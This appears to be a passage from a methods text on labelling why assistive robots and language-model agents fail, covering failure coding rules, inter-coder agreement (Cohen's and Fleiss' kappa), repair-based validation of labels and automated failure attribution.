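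Data from one assistance policy can't show how people would respond to another. Recalculating a robot's help with the true goal had the same limit, because it kept the commands people had given in response to the original help. One way to check whether a score will carry over is to record people at several levels of help, as Aronson and Short did, and score the inference separately at each level. If accuracy hardly changes from direct control to strong help, a policy in between is probably safe to evaluate on the recordings, but if accuracy drops sharply, the policy needs a live test. The recordings also need an independent record of the true goal. Otherwise, a user who gives in and accepts the wrong cup will be recorded as having wanted it.

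## Labelling failures after the session

Researchers can also use recordings to find out where a complete assistant went wrong. In failure coding, they label each failed session with a type of cause. This requires only a record of the session, so it works even for systems they can't take apart. But the labels are judgements, and it is hard to check whether they are right.

### From recordings to labels

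Suppose the robot arm failed to deliver the right cup in 300 of 1,000 sessions. The researcher first chooses which failures to study. A random sample of 100 would be enough, unless one kind of task produced most of the failures. In that case, the researcher can take equal numbers from each kind to include enough sessions of the rarer ones, then weight the results to avoid distorting the total.

The next step is to define the categories, such as inference error, interaction-design error and execution error, and give an example of each. Coders also need a category for sessions they can't explain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which deals with assistants that write software, recommends the verdict "unresolved" when the evidence fits several causes. It also recommends ruling out faults in the test before blaming the assistant, because a badly written task can make a correct action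 look wrong.

Some sessions contain several faults, so researchers need a rule for deciding which to label. Suppose the arm heads for cup B, the user steers it back towards A, and the arm then takes over so forcefully that the user gives up. Coders would record an inference error if they label the first error, but an interaction-design error if they label the first one that nobody corrected. They can also record both, but then the percentages may add up to more than 100. Changing the rule can therefore change the results for the same assistant.

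At least two people then label the same sessions without seeing each other's answers, and the researcher compares their labels before they discuss any disagreements.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders who guessed would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. Suppose two coders label 100 failed sessions like this:

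| | Second coder: inference error | Second coder: other fault |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: inference error | 30 | 10 |
| First coder: other fault | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 80 sessions. Each of them calls 40% of the sessions inference errors, so by chance they would agree in 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 of cases. Then

κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

A higher percentage of agreement can go with a lower kappa. Suppose the coders agree on 2 inference errors and 88 other faults, and each finds 5 inference errors that the other does not. They now agree on 90 of the 100 sessions. But each coder found 7 inference errors, so chance alone would give an agreement of 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.87, and kappa is only 0.23. Fleiss' kappa applies the same correction to three or more coders.

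### Wrong targets in a simulated kitchen

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, studied the failures of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It had failed in 893 of 2,413 attempts at simulated kitchen tasks. They sampled 193 of these failures from five groups of tasks, taking at most 50 per group and three per task, and labelled the first visible error that diverted the robot in each. They then weighted the results by the number of failures in each group.

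| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | 24% | Asked to put a chicken drumstick in the freezer, the robot picks up a banana |
| Order or progress error | 19% | Asked to heat bread and a kebab, it shuts the oven with the kebab still on the plate |
| Physical failure on a task it has completed in other trials | 38% | A pitcher tips over and falls after the robot lets go of it |
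| Physical failure on a task it has not completed in at least five trials | 15% | The gripper can't lift the toast out of the toaster |
| Ran out of time while making progress | 3.7% | – |
| Broke a condition of the task | 0.3% | – |

Shen and colleagues call the first two categories decision errors, and these make up an estimated 43% of failures. For a simple random sample of 193 failures, the 95% interval would be about 36% to 50%. The share also depends on the tasks. In a later set of 85 failures from 50 tasks, they labelled 29 (34%) as decision errors.

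To check consistency, they labelled 45 of the 193 failures a second time. One got no definite label, and 38 of the other 44 (86%) got the same label as before. Given the mix of categories in the table, that is a kappa of roughly 0.8. They do not say whether a different person did the second labelling, so the figure may show only that the same people labelled consistently.

A wrong target is similar to an inference error but distinct from it, because these robots receive an instruction and don't have to work out what the user wants from a push on a joystick. They still have to connect the words to the right object, and that can fail even when the words are clear. In one scene, the robot had to place a tool for peeling a cucumber on the cutting board, but it picked up a knife. Shen and colleagues repeated the scene with RoboHarness-Zero, a system in which a vision-language model supervises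 the robot. The supervisor named the green-handled peeler, but the robot still delivered the knife. It completed the task only after the supervisor moved the gripper to the peeler. Better goal inference would not have helped, because the robot already had the goal in plain words.

Order and progress errors fit the distinction between wrong goals and bad assistance less well. A robot that forgets the kebab may have the right goal but lose track of how much it has done.

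For robots that work alongside people, failure labels match the distinction between inference and interaction-design errors more closely. In *HRIBench* (2026), a robot that takes instructions from a person fails mainly because it misreads the person's cue or starts before the person has finished giving it. A robot that shares a task with a person often has the right intention but reacts too early or too late. *HABIT* (2026) distinguishes between failing to follow a gesture, starting the next step before the person is ready, and physical slips such as a lost grip. These correspond fairly well to inference, interaction-design and execution errors.

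### Finding the error that was never put right

Robots often recover from mistakes, so the first visible error may not be the one that made the session fail. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter rule for a simulated robot that had to drive between parts of a kitchen and handle objects. The robot attempted 20 tasks five times each and failed in 81 of the 100 sessions.

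For each error, coders checked whether the robot completed the affected step within its next three attempts. If not, they watched the rest of the session and excluded any error that the robot corrected later. They then labelled the earliest remaining error that prevented success. For example, if the robot never grasped an object but still tried to put it down, they labelled this a grasping failure. If the robot could not reach the object because it had stopped in a bad position, they labelled this a positioning failure.

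By this rule, 17 failures came from planning (21%), 21 from navigation and positioning (26%) and 43 from handling the object (53%). Planning failures included both choosing the wrong target and acting at the wrong stage of the task, so the 21% does not measure wrong goals alone.

The language model GPT-5.6 Sol, run three times on each session, suggested where the failure lay, and three people checked its suggestions. These reviewers sorted 30 randomly chosen failures into three categories and agreed unanimously on 26 (Fleiss' κ = 0.86). In a second check with 11 narrower categories, they agreed unanimously on 24 of 30 (κ = 0.79), and their majority label matched the original one in 27. The reviewers in the second check did not know which version of the robot they were watching, which is a useful precaution because a reviewer who knows that a robot has a new tool for positioning itself may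 be slower to blame its position.

A match of 27 in 30 shows that other reviewers applying the same rule mostly arrive at the same label, but it doesn't measure how much of the failure the label explains. Wang and colleagues added four repairs to the robot: plans drawn from demonstration videos, a memory of earlier camera images, a correction for where it stands and a correction for its hand. When they repeated the same 100 sessions, successes rose from 19 to 47.

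| Original label | Sessions | Succeeded after repairs | Failed with the same label | Failed with another label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 17 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Navigation and positioning | 21 | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| Handling the object | 43 | 9 | 34 | 0 |

Twelve of the 38 failures that had started with planning or positioning became failures to handle the object, because the robot got further than before and then failed at this later step. A table with one cause per session cannot show these later faults, so a 21% share for planning does not mean that perfect planning would prevent 21% of the failures.

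### Does the label predict which repair works?

If labels identify causes, a repair aimed at one category should mostly fix sessions from that category. When Wang and colleagues added the demonstration plans, eight failed sessions became successes, and five of those had been labelled as planning failures. Planning made up only 21% of all failures, so if the repair had worked regardless of the label, only one or two of the eight would have been planning failures. Later, correcting the robot's position fixed 15 sessions, 11 of them labelled as navigation or positioning failures. Correcting the hand fixed ten, including nine handling failures, but this is weaker evidence because handling failures were by then the most common kind.

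Shen and colleagues' labels did not pass this test. RoboHarness-Zero uses a language model to choose targets and track progress, which should help most with decision errors. With GPT-6 Astra as supervisor, it rescued 11 of the 29 decision failures (38%) and 24 of the 50 physical failures (48%). The difference could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that decision errors were easier to repair. One reason may be that the supervisor can also take over the arm, which lets it repair more than decisions. Shen and colleagues labelled the failures before checking which ones the supervisor rescued, so knowing the results did not influence the labels.

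Luck is another reason. Shen and colleagues ran the same scenes without a supervisor and repeated the original instruction every eight seconds. This succeeded in 17 of the 85 scenes where the robot had failed before, and failed in 19 of the 115 where it had succeeded. One physical category consists of tasks that the robot has completed in other trials, so another attempt has a fair chance of success without any repair. To test the labels properly, researchers would need to compare the supervised runs with these unsupervised ones within each category.

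A label is easier to test if its definition includes a repair. In *DeepInsight II*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) use five labels for faults that arise where one layer of a robot hands over to another, such as when the planning layer passes a task to the layer that moves the arm. Each label has a specific repair, which they try in simulation and on a physical robot. A researcher could do the same for the two cups. If the label is right, a session labelled "inference error" should succeed once the robot has the true goal, and one labelled "took too much control" should succeed once the robot yields to the user.

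### Conversations and automated attribution

*Collaborative Gym* (2024) provides an early set of failure categories for language-model assistants. It labels 150 sessions in which a language-model agent worked with a real person and 150 in which it worked with a simulated user. It reports communication failures in 65% of the sessions with real people and 80% of those with simulated users, poor situational awareness in 40% and 47%, and poor awareness of the environment in 28% and 13%. A session could have several labels.

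Communication failures, such as working without telling the user or giving no estimate of when the work would be done, are interaction-design errors. The other categories are harder to place, since an agent with poor situational awareness might have misread what the user wanted or just lost track of the work. The simulated sessions had more communication failures than the real ones and fewer cases of poor awareness of the environment, and both differences are too large to attribute to chance. The difference in situational awareness was smaller and could easily be due to chance. A team that studied only simulated users would therefore overestimate how common communication failures are and underestimate how common poor awareness of the environment is.

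Reading hundreds of sessions takes a lot of time, so later research has tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for systems in which several language-model agents work together. A program reads the record of a failed task and must name the agent most responsible and the step at which the error occurred. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) uses two scores. Step accuracy is the share of failures in which the program finds the earliest step whose error caused the failure. Agent accuracy only requires the chosen step to belong to the right agent. If an agent makes the mistake at step 2 and the program blames the same agent's message at step 8, the answer counts as right for the agent and wrong for the step.

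Neither score shows which kind of error the assistant made. A chatbot that works alone is the only agent, so naming the agent is trivial. Finding the right step helps more, but the assistant may have misunderstood the user at that step or answered before it had the facts, so the program would also need to choose a category. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports a comparison of four automated judges in which the best reached a kappa of 0.76 with human category labels. That is respectable agreement, but it measures how well the judge matches people's labels, which may be wrong themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that combining several automated readers is not enough to make the results reliable. Copies of one model are likely to miss the same things, which is a reason to have people check the labels, as Wang and colleagues did.

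The cause a labeller blames also depends on how much of the session the record shows. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, had language models write programs for a simulated robot and revise them after failures. On a task where the robot had to hang up a tool, a model that received one report per attempt kept blaming the final reach and rewriting it, although the robot had misjudged the position of the tool's ring much earlier. Its programs succeeded in 7% of new trials. Reports on each skill the robot had used revealed the error, and success rose to 90%. But the more detailed reports didn't help on a syringe-packing task, where success was 90% with one report per attempt and 50% with a report per skill.

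*DoVer* (2025) tests a suspected cause instead of relying on the label alone. It forms a hypothesis about which step caused the failure, changes that step and reruns the task from there. If the suspected fault was misreading the user at the third message, the test would insert the correct goal at that point. If it was answering too early, the test would replace the answer with a question. A successful rerun supports the label, but only if repeated reruns without the change mostly fail.

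The method works only if developers can save a session and restart it from any step, which takes considerable engineering work in some systems. DoVer's tests covered web searches and maths problems with GPT-4o and Qwen3. A language model judged part of the results, such as whether the task had progressed, so its errors could confirm a wrong label. Rerunning a session with a person also requires a simulated user, because the person would remember the first attempt.

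### What users can know about the cause

Users can help explain a failure because they experienced it and know what they wanted. In the 12-person study by Fu and colleagues, users complained about CASPER's wrong guesses and also complained that another system, SAPS, "often resisted their inputs".

The two complaints suggest different faults, and the set-up lets researchers check them. Users of SAPS said their goal aloud, so the system did not have to infer it. The resistance is therefore unlikely to come from a wrong inference, unless the system misheard or, like the robot with the knife, failed to connect the words to the right object. More likely, its movements were poor or it left the user too little control. Fu and colleagues found that CASPER inferred the right goal less often than their own method did, which supports the users' explanation.

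CASPER's users were also in a good position to judge, because each offer of help showed them the robot's guess about their goal. When a robot moves without making such an offer, the user has to infer its guess from the motion. If the arm swings away from cup A to avoid a vase, a user who hasn't noticed the vase may think it is heading for B and report an inference error, when the robot only failed to explain its path.

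The ratings in the same study show that users easily confuse the two. Participants rated Fu and colleagues' method as better at inferring their goals than every alternative, including SAPS, which was given the goal. They may have based this rating on how well the robot helped them. Eleven of the 12 participants also preferred that method overall, and a general liking for it could have raised all its ratings.

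Researchers can get more reliable evidence by asking users what they wanted and noticed instead of why the robot failed. They could replay the session and ask the user which cup they wanted at each moment and when the arm got in the way. They could then compare the answers with the probabilities the robot recorded for each cup. If the robot gave cup A a high probability while the user wanted A and felt hindered, the fault lies in how it helped. People may misremember their goal once they know how the session ended, so it is safer to ask for the goal before the session and use the replay only to check whether it changed.

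### When coders agree on the wrong cause

Coders who don't know the user's true goal must guess it from the recording, much as the robot had to guess it during the session. For example, a video might show the arm moving to cup A while the user pushes against it throughout. Two coders might agree that the robot chose the right cup but took too much control, when the user actually wanted cup B, which stood behind A. More coders would probably make the same mistake, since they would all see the same misleading video. A record of what the user asked for would let coders identify the wrong goal.

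A category's name can also contain an untested explanation. In *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked eight robotics experts to find the causes of failure in 500 recordings of household tasks. They grouped the results into ten categories, including "task confusion" for a robot that put a chicken on a shoe rack. The video doesn't show whether the robot mixed up two tasks or mistook the rack for a fridge shelf. Rasouli and colleagues also divided the videos among the experts, so agreement can't be measured for any video that only one of them watched.

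Knowing that a session failed affects what coders look for. If the arm waits three seconds before helping, the wait looks like a fault when the user later gives up, but like appropriate restraint when the session ends well. The reviewers in the second check by Wang and colleagues did not know which version of the robot they saw, but all 30 sessions were failures, so the check could not detect this bias. To test for it, researchers could mix in successful sessions, stop every recording before the end and ask coders to mark any errors seen so far.

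Researchers also need to label successful sessions to find out whether a common fault does much harm. *MECoBench* (2026), which tests teams of AI agents in simulated environments, compares how often each fault occurs in failed and successful sessions. In tasks that the agents could do in parallel, 22.9% of sessions contained a grab conflict, in which agents tried to take the same object. Grab conflicts were 1.5 times as common in failed sessions as in successful ones, but 71.4% of the sessions with a conflict succeeded.

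The published figures imply that about 30% of failed sessions had a grab conflict, but so did about 21% of successful ones. The success rate was only nine points lower with a conflict than without, and conflicts may not account for all of that difference, because a crowded room could make both conflicts and failures more likely. A researcher who looked only at failures could therefore overstate the effect of conflicts by blaming them for nearly a third of the failures.
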